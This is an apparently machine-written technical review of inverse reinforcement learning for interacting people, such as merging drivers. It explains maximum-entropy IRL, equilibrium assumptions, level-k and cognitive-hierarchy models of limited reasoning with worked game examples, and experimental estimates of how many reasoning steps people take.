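# Learning rewards from behaviour when people's depth of reasoning about each other is unknown

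## Why learning rewards from interacting people needs a model of their reasoning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. IRL instead starts from demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of states and actions, and searches for a reward function that explains the behaviour.

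Copying behaviour directly is simpler than learning rewards and works as long as circumstances stay the same, but rewards become useful when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL alongside a tradition in econometrics that does much the same thing. It gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate hardly varied, past sales could not show the effect of a lower one. Economists instead estimated what car buyers want and computed how those buyers would act under other taxes. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips.

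Researchers recognised from the start that many different reward functions fit any given behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits all behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Every IRL method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the reward functions that fit.

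### The maximum-entropy form

The principle behind most of the work on interacting people comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to model the routes that taxi drivers choose. They describe a path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take the reward of the path to be a weighted sum of those features. The reward weights, written θ, are what the observer wants to learn. If f(path) lists the feature totals along a path, then

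P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over all possible paths, so that the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and a path worth two units more about 7.4 times. A driver who takes a poor route has done something improbable but not impossible, and one odd trip does not ruin the estimate.

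The exponential form follows from two requirements that Ziebart and colleagues place on the distribution over paths. It must reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations and, among the many distributions that do so, it must have the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no assumptions beyond those averages. The form is exact only where each action determines the next state. Where chance also affects the next state, they use an approximation.

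The observer then fits the weights by maximum likelihood, looking for the θ that makes the recorded paths most probable. The observer starts from a guess, computes which paths it predicts, and compares the predicted feature totals with those of the recorded paths. If the drivers covered more motorway than predicted, the observer raises the weight on motorway. The adjustments stop when the totals agree.

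Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records collected over twelve weeks from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using a road network of more than 300,000 segments. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The features of a road segment included its type, speed and number of lanes. The model does not represent other drivers as people with plans of their own. This omission is tolerable when predicting a route across a city, but much less so when predicting the few seconds in which two cars approach the same gap.

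### Where the likelihood breaks down

The standard description of such an encounter is a Markov game, a sequential decision problem with several agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent has its own reward function, which may depend on what the others do, and its own policy, which gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. For two cars at the end of a lane, the state contains their positions and speeds, and the merging driver's reward depends on whether the other driver leaves room.

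To apply the maximum-entropy idea here, the observer needs to know how much reward agent i could expect from each action. With one other agent, j, that quantity is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ pᵢ(aⱼ | s) · [ Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + γ · Vᵢ(s′) ]

The sum runs over the other agent's possible actions aⱼ. Rᵢ is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, Vᵢ is the value of continuing from there, and γ is the discount on future value. The term pᵢ(aⱼ | s) is the probability that agent i assigns to agent j taking action aⱼ in state s. This term is difficult because it describes agent i's belief, whereas the corresponding probabilities in a single-agent problem describe the world, and an observer can often measure them.

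A small invented example shows how much this term affects the inferred reward. A driver can wait, for a reward of 0, or merge. Merging has a reward of a for the progress made if the other driver yields, and a reward of −b for the danger if the other driver does not. If the merging driver thinks the other will yield with probability q, merging has an expected reward of qa − (1 − q)b. Suppose that over many such encounters the driver merges exactly half the time. Under the exponential rule, the two options must then have the same expected reward, so b/a = q/(1 − q). The same recorded behaviour therefore fits a driver who expects the other to yield half the time and weighs danger and progress equally, one who expects it nine times in ten and weighs danger nine times as heavily as progress, and one who expects it one time in five and weighs danger a quarter as heavily as progress.

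So the observer cannot write down the likelihood of the demonstrations as a function of the reward weights alone. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) make the same point formally in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, noting that it is hard to break the joint probability of everyone's actions into separate policies without specifying how the agents reason about one another. Counting how often drivers in the other lane yield gives q, the merging driver's expectation, only if that expectation is right.

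### Equilibrium: everyone's expectations are correct

If we assume that each driver correctly predicts the other's behaviour, we are assuming an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently, and each agent's policy is a best response to the policies the others actually follow. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal such as a traffic light may coordinate the agents' choices, and no agent could gain by being the only one to depart from it. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, set out five versions of the two-player problem. In each, the observer assumes that the players meet a different solution concept, or standard of joint rationality. The observer has to choose one before learning anything about the rewards.

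*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) presents such a method for games that consist of a single simultaneous move. The method replaces optimality with regret, the amount a player would have gained by switching to another action. Because the true reward weights are unknown, it requires the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the demonstrated behaviour under *every* possible set of weights. Many predictions meet this requirement, so the method chooses the one with maximum entropy. It tolerates imperfect players because the predicted behaviour only has to do as well as theirs.

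Strict Nash equilibrium is less forgiving. Its agents never choose an inferior action, so a single slip in the data would have probability zero under the true rewards. For this reason Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard it as incompatible with the maximum-entropy approach, and they turn to a noisier relative, the logistic quantal response equilibrium. Quantal response means that better actions are more likely but not certain:

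πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(λ · Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ · Qᵢ(s, a′))

with the sum in the denominator running over all of agent i's actions a′. The rationality coefficient λ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes to pick the best action every time. (Some authors use the inverse of λ and call it the temperature.) For an equilibrium the formula has to hold for all agents at once, with each Qᵢ computed from the policies that the others really follow, errors included.

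Agent i's policy depends on agent j's, which depends on agent i's, so the definition gives conditions that the policies must satisfy together, and an observer cannot compute the policies directly from reward weights. Yu and colleagues avoid this circularity by defining their own solution concept. They imagine the agents taking turns, each making a quantal response to the others' current actions, and use the long-run distribution of this process as the joint policy. The probability of each agent's action given the others' actions then has a simple exponential form, which can be used to fit rewards. In tasks that mix cooperation and competition, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true rewards, which were known.

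*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) describes equilibrium as an endless regress, in which one agent acts on a belief about a second agent, who acts on a belief about the first, and so on. It adds that computing such an equilibrium in a Markov game is normally intractable. It is hard to believe that a driver with two seconds to decide reasons this way. However, people can reach an equilibrium without thinking it through. Yu and colleagues point to results in game theory showing that many simple adaptive strategies, in which each agent keeps adjusting to experience, converge to a correlated equilibrium. Commuters who have merged at the same junction for years may well have accurate expectations of each other, but assuming equilibrium is much less justified for strangers in an unfamiliar situation.

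Adding noise doesn't fix this either. Quantal response equilibrium allows for people who choose badly, but it still assumes that their expectations about others are correct. A driver who confidently expects others to yield where nobody does is acting on a wrong prediction rather than choosing noisily, so a lower λ describes this behaviour poorly.

### Roles assigned in advance

A second approach is to decide beforehand who adapts to whom. In a leader-follower model, the leader commits to a course and the follower responds to it. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) applies a similar idea to a car merging from a ramp, where the distribution of the merging car's future path depends on what the observer's own car plans to do.

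Assuming that each agent already knew the other's trajectory is attractive for learning rewards because it splits the game into single-agent problems. Tian and colleagues (2021) describe the practice as running maximum-entropy IRL once for each agent, with the other agent's recorded trajectory treated as known. The term pᵢ(aⱼ | s) disappears because agent i no longer has to predict agent j's actions.

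This assumes that the agent knows a lot, though its knowledge differs from what equilibrium requires. The agent need not understand the other's motives, but it must have foreseen the other's actual path, including the parts that were reactions to its own. The observer may also assign the roles wrongly. If the supposed follower was actually leading, the fitted weights will misdescribe that driver, and Tian and colleagues warn that an observer has to select demonstrations carefully to avoid this.

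### A reasoning level that the observer must infer

The remaining option is to let people be wrong about each other in a structured way, by assuming that each person carries out only a limited number of steps of "what will they do, given what they think I will do". A driver at the bottom level treats other cars as obstacles. A driver one level up expects other drivers to do that and plans accordingly, and drivers at each further level respond to those one level below. The number of steps is the person's reasoning level, which some papers call the "intelligence level". Fixing the level determines the expectation pᵢ(aⱼ | s) and ends the regress after a few steps, so the likelihood can be computed.

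The depth of reasoning differs from person to person, and cameras and GPS traces do not record it. It is therefore a latent variable, which affects the data but is not observed directly. The observer can only assign probabilities to its possible values and update them as more behaviour is recorded. Tian and colleagues (2021) do this while learning the reward weights, so they do not have to assume an equilibrium or divide people into leaders and followers beforehand.

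These agents know less than equilibrium players do, but each must still know what an opponent one level down wants in order to predict how that opponent will act. The model therefore assumes that the players know one another's rewards and only the observer does not. In the 2021 formulation, each agent also assumes that its opponents have the same rationality coefficient as it does. Agents may misjudge how deeply the others reason, since everyone above the bottom level assumes the others are exactly one level below them. If the bottom level is 0, a level-1 driver who meets a level-2 driver underestimates the other's depth, a level-3 driver who meets a level-0 driver overestimates it, and a level-2 driver who meets a level-1 driver judges it correctly.

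### Theory of mind

All this presupposes what psychologists call theory of mind, an agent's model of what others want, believe and will do. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) illustrates it with a friend who fails to turn up for coffee. You first suppose that she got distracted. Then you remember that the café has a second branch next to her office, and conclude that she is probably there, wondering why you did not come.

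Jara-Ettinger proposes that such reasoning is itself a form of IRL. People expect others to act so as to gain reward and avoid cost, given what they believe about the world. They predict someone's actions by running this model forward from supposed beliefs and desires, and infer those beliefs and desires by running it backward from the actions. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built a working model that infers what a person wants, believes and can see from how that person moves through a small environment. The ambiguity described earlier also arises here, because different combinations of mental states can explain the same action. The observer therefore has to consider several explanations and weight each by how well it fits.

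Jara-Ettinger also notes that human theory of mind may succeed because it only approximates how people choose, leaving out whatever helps little with prediction. This matters for games because a driver's model of the other driver would then be a simplification, and there is no general reason for the expectations drawn from it to be correct.

An observer uses theory of mind to infer what interacting people want, while those people use it on each other, to a depth the observer cannot see. Both their rewards and their level of reasoning are therefore unknown, and earlier work simplified the problem by assuming one of the two. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, describe a model by Yoshida and colleagues in which all agents share the same known rewards, so only the others' level of sophistication has to be inferred. Equilibrium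 methods instead fix how people reason and infer what they want. Someone observing strangers in traffic knows neither their rewards nor their level of reasoning, and so needs a way to estimate reward weights while the level stays hidden. The observer also needs to know under what conditions the level can be inferred from behaviour at all, since a shallow reasoner with one set of wants may act just like a deeper reasoner with another.

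## Models of limited reasoning about others

To compute how likely a demonstration is, an observer needs the probabilities that each driver assigns to the other's actions. Models of limited reasoning provide these probabilities by defining behaviour in steps, starting with an agent who does not think about anyone else's plans. Behavioural economists developed these models for games in which all players move once, at the same time, and robotics researchers later applied them to driving.

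### Level-k reasoning

Rosemarie Nagel proposed an early version in 1995 to explain how people play a guessing game. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average of all the numbers (Lin, 2022, *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*).

Suppose the fraction is two thirds. People who pick a number at random will average about 50. A player who expects everyone else to do that should choose two thirds of 50, or about 33. A player who expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose 22, and the next step gives 15. If the steps go on forever, the answer falls to 0, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

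The level-k model formalises these steps, starting from a non-strategic level-0 policy. For k ≥ 1, a level-k agent makes a best response to opponents who are all level k−1. The rules of the game do not determine the level-0 policy, so the modeller has to choose it. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, use the most common choice, in which level 0 picks every action with equal probability. Level 0 may not describe any real person, and may exist only as a level-1 agent's idea of other people.

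### Cognitive hierarchies

To predict level 3, a level-4 agent in this model has to work out what levels 0, 1 and 2 would do, yet oddly it is certain that nobody reasons at those levels. Camerer, Ho and Chong fixed this in 2004 with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a level-k agent responds to a mixture of all lower levels.

They assume that reasoning levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, so that the share of people at level k is

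f(k) = τᵏ · e^(−τ) / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. An agent knows the relative shares of the levels below its own but believes that nobody reasons as deeply as it does. It therefore drops level k and everything above, and rescales the remaining shares to sum to one:

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [ f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1) ]  for each level h below k

Camerer and colleagues recommended τ = 1.5, though later measurements cast doubt on this value. At τ = 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 agent then believes that 40% of the others are level 0 and 60% are level 1. In the guessing game, it expects an average of 40 and chooses 27, whereas a level-2 agent in the level-k model chooses 22.

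In the cognitive hierarchy model, an agent that reasons more deeply leaves out less of the distribution of reasoning levels, so its beliefs get closer to the true share of agents at each level. This does not happen in the level-k model, where a level-10 agent expects to meet only level-9 agents, however rare they are.

In *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) point out that a policy designed for opponents of one level can perform badly against opponents of another, so they have their automated car respond to a mixture of levels. Their mixture differs slightly from the original by Camerer and colleagues. It consists of level-k agents, each of whom is sure that everyone else is one level down, whereas the lower-level agents in the original hold mixed beliefs themselves. The two versions give different policies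 from level 3 upwards.

### Few steps of reasoning and noisy choices

The agents described so far choose perfectly given what they expect others to do, and err only because those expectations are wrong. In a quantal response equilibrium, agents have correct expectations but choose noisily, making a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. Wright and Leyton-Brown call the first departure from perfect play "limited iterative strategic thinking" and the second "cost-proportional errors".

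Multiplying every reward in a game by ten shows the difference. A noisy player with correct expectations then makes far fewer mistakes, because each mistake loses more reward. A player who wrongly expects the other driver to yield keeps making the same mistake, because the scale of the rewards does not affect that expectation.

Limited depth of reasoning and noisy choice can be hard to tell apart in data. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite Rogers and colleagues, who noticed that cognitive hierarchy and quantal response equilibrium often make similar predictions. But across ten sets of experimental data, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a model that included both departures predicted people's behaviour best, and they conclude that the two are separate phenomena.

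The crudest way to add noise to the level-k model is to give each level a fixed probability of error. All wrong actions are then equally likely, no matter how much reward the agent loses by taking them, and higher-level agents ignore these errors when they predict what lower-level agents will do.

Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k, does this more carefully. Each agent above level 0 makes a quantal response to the level below and accounts for that level also being noisy. Agents at different levels may have different rationality coefficients, and a level-2 agent may be wrong about the coefficient of level-1 agents. The quantal cognitive hierarchy applies the same idea to a mixture of levels. With Poisson-distributed levels, it needs two parameters, the average number of steps τ and the rationality coefficient λ.

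The predictions of quantal models depend on the units of reward. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that adding a constant to every payoff does not change the predictions, but doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

### A worked example: Go or Yield

Suppose two drivers reach the same gap and each chooses Go or Yield. A driver who goes while the other yields gains p. If both go, each loses c. A driver who yields gets 0 whatever the other does. In the earlier merging example, one driver's expectation was a free parameter, but here the reasoning level determines it.

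If a driver expects the other to go with probability g, the expected reward of going is

Q(Go) = (1 − g) · p − g · c = p − (p + c) · g

and the expected reward of yielding is 0. With only two options, the quantal response formula reduces to

P(Go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · Q(Go)))

Let p = 2, c = 1 and λ = 2, and let level 0 choose uniformly.

- **Level 0** goes with probability 0.50.
- **Level 1** expects g = 0.50, so going is worth 2 − 3 × 0.50 = 0.50. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73.
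- **Level 2** expects g = 0.73, so going is worth 2 − 3 × 0.73 = −0.19. The probability of going falls to 0.40.
- **Level 3** expects g = 0.40, so going is worth 0.79, and the probability rises to 0.83.

The probabilities alternate because each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Going has a positive expected reward only if the other driver goes less than p/(p + c) of the time, which is two thirds here. Level 0 goes less often than that, so level 1 mostly goes. Level 1 is then above the threshold, so level 2 mostly yields, and level 3 mostly goes. The drivers all have the same rewards and the same λ, so none is bolder or more timid by nature.

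More steps of reasoning take these drivers further from equilibrium. In the quantal response equilibrium where both drivers follow the same policy, each goes with probability 0.6. The probability is 0.28 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 5, and it eventually swings between about 0.15 and 0.96. If the drivers are noisier, the swings die out. At λ = 1, drivers at the first four levels go with probability 0.50, 0.62, 0.53 and 0.60, and the probability settles at 0.57 at higher levels.

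A cognitive hierarchy also damps the alternation. With τ = 1.5 and λ = 2, a level-2 driver expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers, who together go 64% of the time. This is just under the threshold, so the level-2 driver goes with probability 0.54, and a level-3 driver goes with probability 0.59. The choice of model therefore determines whether a level-2 driver is more likely to yield or to go.

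A driver's belief about the other's noise matters just as much. Suppose a level-2 driver has λ = 2 but thinks that level-1 drivers have λ = 1. The driver then expects them to go 62% of the time instead of 73%, and the driver's own probability of going rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The driver would also expect 62% if they thought that just over half of other drivers were level 1 with λ = 2 and the rest were level 0. Stahl and Wilson preferred this second interpretation of the extra parameter, in which a low coefficient means that some opponents are level 0.

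The levels do not alternate in every game. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno, 2018) analyses the main types of symmetric two-player, two-action game, using cognitive hierarchies without noise. In the prisoner's dilemma, one action is best whatever the opponent does, so every level above 0 takes it. In the stag hunt, where players do best by matching each other, every level above 1 chooses the same action as level 1.

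Only the snowdrift game, often called Chicken, separates the levels. In it, as in the Go/Yield game, a player does best by doing the opposite of the opponent. A level-2 player's best action can depend on how many level-0 players it expects. In the Go/Yield game with perfect responses, for example, a level-2 driver yields unless it believes that more than two thirds of the others are level 0.

Alternation also means that different levels can behave alike. If the drivers in the Go/Yield example chose without noise, levels 1 and 3 would both always go. With noise, their probabilities of going are still close, at 0.73 and 0.83. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives an even simpler case, a game about dividing a quantity q. If level 0 proposes s, the best response of level 1 is q − s, and the best response of level 2 to that is s again. A player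 who has not thought about the opponent therefore makes the same proposal as one who has reasoned two steps ahead.

### From a single choice to a Markov game

Real drivers make a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. The level-k construction still works in a Markov game, with policies in place of single actions. Once agent j's level k−1 policy is fixed, agent i can treat agent j as a predictable part of the environment and faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

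Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other agents as part of the environment is exact if their policies are fixed and fails if they are learning at the same time. The level-k model satisfies the fixed-policy condition by construction, because a level-k agent believes that its opponents follow a fixed level k−1 policy.

In the version that Tian and colleagues used in 2021 to learn drivers' rewards, the value of an action to a level-k agent satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of the state that follows:

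Qᵢᵏ(s, aᵢ) = Σ πⱼᵏ⁻¹(aⱼ | s) · [ Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + γ · max Qᵢᵏ(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over the other agent's actions aⱼ, and the maximum is over agent i's own next actions a′. The other agent's level k−1 policy, πⱼᵏ⁻¹(aⱼ | s), replaces the belief pᵢ(aⱼ | s), which had prevented the likelihood from being computed. Agent i's policy πᵢᵏ is then a quantal response to these values, given by the earlier formula with Qᵢᵏ in place of Qᵢ.

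An algorithm called value iteration solves the Bellman equation. It starts from an arbitrary guess at the values of all states and actions, puts the guess into the equation's right-hand side and takes the result as the next guess. Because γ is less than 1, each round shrinks the error, so the values converge.

The modeller specifies a level-0 policy for each agent, runs value iteration once per agent to get the level-1 policies, and uses those to compute level 2. For two drivers and two levels above level 0, the modeller solves four single-agent problems, with no circular conditions to satisfy. These problems can still be large. The grid of positions and speeds for two cars in Tian and colleagues' merging task has 250,000 states. Li and colleagues limit the computation by having drivers plan only three one-second steps ahead and then plan again.

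If level-0 players choose actions uniformly at random, the assumption that players know one another's rewards matters only from level 2 upwards. A level-1 driver can predict a random opponent without knowing what the opponent wants, so the level-1 policy depends only on that driver's own rewards.

The Bellman equation and the quantal policy are slightly inconsistent. The agent expects its opponent to make errors, but because the Bellman equation takes a maximum, the agent plans as if it will make none itself in later steps. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead uses a "soft" Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum with the smooth approximation (1/λ) · log Σ exp(λ · Q). Garrido-Merchán uses this equation with quantal response so that planning and acting follow the same rule.

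### What level 0 does

Every higher level in the hierarchy depends on how level 0 is defined, and papers on driving define it in different ways. Choosing actions uniformly at random is an awkward definition for driving, since a level-1 driver would then have to plan around cars that brake and accelerate at random. Li and colleagues use a level-0 driver that pursues the same rewards as other drivers but treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles. Tian and colleagues use a similar level 0 for their simulated agents, but theirs considers only the immediate reward.

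In an earlier paper by Tian and colleagues, on two people crossing a room to different exits, the level-0 agent is a follower. It treats the other agent's next move as known and chooses a quantal response to it, considering only the immediate reward. This changes what a level-1 agent has to predict, because the other agent's action now depends on the level-1 agent's own choice.

The Go/Yield game shows how much the definition matters. Because the game has only one move, treating the other car as stationary can mean assuming it stays out of the gap. The table gives the probability of going, again with p = 2, c = 1 and λ = 2.

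| Level-0 policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses uniformly | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Treats the other car as stationary, outside the gap | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Follows the other's announced move | 0.12 if the other goes, 0.98 if it yields | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

If level 0 ignores the other car's movement, it drives into the gap, so level 1 gives way and level 2 takes advantage of that. If level 0 instead follows the other car's lead, level 1 expects the other car to make room and drives into the gap, so level 2 is careful.

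Which level is aggressive differs between the simulations. Li and colleagues describe their level-1 driver as cautious and their level-2 driver as aggressive. At a simulated crossroads, their automated car went ahead of a level-1 driver but let a level-2 driver go first. In the room-crossing task, the level-1 agents were aggressive. Two level-1 agents tended to collide because each expected the other to give way, and two level-2 agents were slow because both held back. Mixed pairs did best because each agent behaved as the other expected.

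A reasoning level is hard to interpret without knowing the level-0 policy it is defined from. Two studies that assume different level-0 policies may be describing the same driving even if one estimates that most drivers are level 1 and the other that most are level 2.

### Agents who learn about each other during play

The agents in these Markov games never revise their assumptions about how deeply others reason. A level-2 driver who expects a level-1 opponent keeps expecting one, even when the other car's behaviour doesn't fit. This is harmless over a single move, but in a longer encounter people can learn how others reason by watching what they do.

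Lin extends the cognitive hierarchy to games with several stages, building on earlier work with Palfrey. Each agent starts with the truncated beliefs described above and revises them by Bayes' rule after every move, giving more weight to the levels that made the observed move more likely. It also anticipates that it will keep learning later in the game. An agent can rule out some levels, but never level 0, because a player who acts at random might do anything. A level-1 agent learns nothing about levels, since it believes that everyone else is level 0.

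Lin's main example is a puzzle about dirty faces. Two players each have a clean or a dirty face and can see only the other's. If at least one face is dirty, both players hear an announcement of this. In each period, each player either waits or claims that their own face is dirty, and the first claim ends the game. A player who claims correctly earns a reward, a player who claims wrongly loses 1, and delay shrinks both the reward and the loss.

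A player who sees a clean face knows from the announcement that their own must be dirty, and claims at once. A player who sees a dirty face has to wait. If the other player also waits, a player who reasons perfectly can be certain that their own face is dirty, because the other would have claimed on seeing a clean one. In equilibrium the player therefore claims in the second period.

A level-2 player cannot be so sure, because the other may be a level-0 player who waited by chance. Suppose a face is dirty with probability one half and τ = 1.5, so the level-2 player starts out 40% confident that the other is level 0 and 60% confident that they are level 1. A level-0 player waits half the time whatever they see, while a level-1 player waits only on seeing a dirty face. After one period of waiting, the possibilities have these weights:

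- own face dirty, other player level 0: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10
- own face dirty, other player level 1: 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30
- own face clean, other player level 0: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10
- own face clean, other player level 1: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0 = 0

The probability that the player's own face is dirty is therefore 0.40/0.50, or 80%. After a second period of waiting, it rises to 87.5%. The player's beliefs about their own face and the other player's level are now linked, because if the face is clean, the other player is certainly level 0, and if it is dirty, the other player is level 1 with probability 75%.

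Whether 80% is enough to act on depends on the rewards. If each period of delay reduces value by 10%, the level-2 player claims in the second period only if a correct claim earns at least about 0.65, and otherwise waits for more evidence. Deeper reasoners claim at the same time or sooner. A level-1 player who sees a dirty face never claims, because they think the other player acts at random and so learn nothing from that player's waiting.

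The predictions here also depend on what "random" means. In a five-period game, a level-0 player who tosses a coin at every move claims in the first period half the time, while one who picks at random among the six complete plans (claim first in one of the five periods, or never claim) does so one time in six. Lin compared the two versions on data from an earlier dirty-faces experiment. The version in which players learn as they go fitted significantly better than the one in which they fix a plan at the start, but not significantly better or worse than a quantal response equilibrium adapted to multi-stage games.

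An agent that is unsure of another agent's level should weigh all the possible levels by their probability, which can lead to a different action than assuming the most likely level. In the Go/Yield game with a uniform level 0, suppose a driver thinks the other driver is level 1 with probability 55% and level 2 with probability 45%. The best response to level 1 alone is to yield. But averaged over both levels, the other driver goes only 58% of the time, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so going has the higher expected reward.

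*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in simulated pursuits. The pursuers had a set of policies, each trained in advance against an evader at one reasoning level, and could switch between them at every step. Choosing the policy that matched the evader's most likely level earned less reward than using a selection rule trained directly on reward. That rule often chose a policy that did not match the evader's true level.

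Agents who learn are much harder for an observer to model. In Tian and colleagues' recursion, the current positions and speeds are enough to predict what a driver of a given level will do. If drivers revise their beliefs about each other, the same driver in the same position may act differently depending on what happened a few seconds earlier, so the observer must also track those beliefs.

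## How deeply people reason in experiments

An observer who treats reasoning level as a hidden variable has to decide in advance how many levels to allow, how common each is, and whether a person keeps the same level from one encounter to the next. The evidence for these choices comes mostly from laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and so can estimate the players' levels without also having to work out what they want.

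### First guesses and later ones

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the guessing game with groups of 15 to 18 people. Three groups had to guess half the average, four had to guess two thirds of it, and three had to guess four thirds. The closest guess won 20 German marks, about $13. Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each round.

Opening guesses averaged 27 in the half groups and 37 in the two-thirds groups, and nobody in either opened with the equilibrium guess of 0. Nagel counted a guess as n steps deep if it was close to 50 multiplied n times by the group's fraction. By this measure, almost half the opening guesses in these groups were one or two steps deep, and only 6–10% were three or more. The rest were near 50, above it, or between the predicted values.

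People who reason only a few steps may be able to reason further. In the half groups, the best guess given what everyone else chose was about 13.5. Two steps of reasoning lead to 12.5 and three lead to about 6, so a player capable of a third step would have done better to stop at two. A person's estimated level therefore partly reflects what they believe about others.

Guesses fell over the four rounds, but Nagel found that people were not reasoning more deeply. They seemed to start from the previous round's average instead of from 50, and two steps remained the most common depth throughout. Suppose the last average was 30 and the target is two thirds of the average. Two steps from 30 give a guess of about 13, but an observer who measures from 50 would count more than three steps. A reward learner that keeps the level-0 policy fixed while drivers get used to a junction could similarly mistake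 their experience for deeper reasoning.

Even a first guess doesn't establish how many steps a player took. With a target of two thirds, 22 is two steps from 50 but one step from 33, and players may not all start from 50. Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, did not assume that they do. They recruited people online and asked each to guess for six different fractions, from 0.3 to 1, without feedback. Whatever their starting point, people who reason in steps should guess 0 when the fraction is 0, and their guesses should rise at a steady or increasing rate as the fraction grows. Hahn and colleagues estimated that about 25% of players fit this pattern. Someone could fit it without reasoning in steps, so this is an upper limit on the share of players who reason that way.

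Any method that infers levels will assign a level even to a person who follows no step-by-step rule, because the posterior over levels always sums to one. The observer therefore has to check separately whether any of the levels explains the behaviour well.

### Experiments with many games per person

Other experimenters had each person play a series of different games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) review this work in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*. In 1994 Stahl and Wilson used ten games in which each player had three actions. They classified about 25% of people as level 1, 50% as level 2 and 25% as equilibrium players, with almost nobody at level 0. The following year they used twelve games and added a "worldly" type, who knows that the other types exist. They found smaller shares of people at higher levels.

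These early estimates are shaky. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that the 1994 level shares add up to more than 100%, and treat that data set as an outlier. They also cite a level-0 share of 17% from the 1995 study, with a confidence interval of 6% to 30%.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had people play 16 two-person guessing games. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earns more the closer their guess is to the target times the other player's guess. Suppose your range is 100 to 500 and your target is 0.7, while the other player's range is 300 to 900 and their target is 1.3. At level 1 you expect an average guess of 600 and choose 420. At level 2 you expect the other player to choose 1.3 times your average of 300, which is 390, so you choose 273. The predictions are so precise that someone is unlikely to match a level by accident in game after game.

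Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which payoff information people looked up before guessing. According to Georganas and colleagues, a fairly large share of people made exactly the guesses that one of the levels predicts. But Hahn and colleagues note that 33 of the 88 subjects could not be assigned a level. If 16 games designed to identify people's levels fail to do so for more than a third of them, a recording of one merge will often be too little to identify a driver's level.

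### How many steps on average

Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated the Poisson mean τ for many games and suggested 1.5 as an "omnibus guess", which later papers often cited as an established finding. Georganas and colleagues report that the estimated mean was higher among more educated people and in simpler games. Yet using the same τ for every game worsened the fit only slightly.

Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the same model on ten published data sets and put τ between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99% probability. (Their introduction gives a lower range, 0.51 to 0.59.) Only Stahl and Wilson's 1994 data supported a value near 1.5. In the four games with more than five actions, the median estimate was lower still, at 0.22. This suggests that the estimates aren't low simply because most of the games had only three actions, too few to distinguish high levels.

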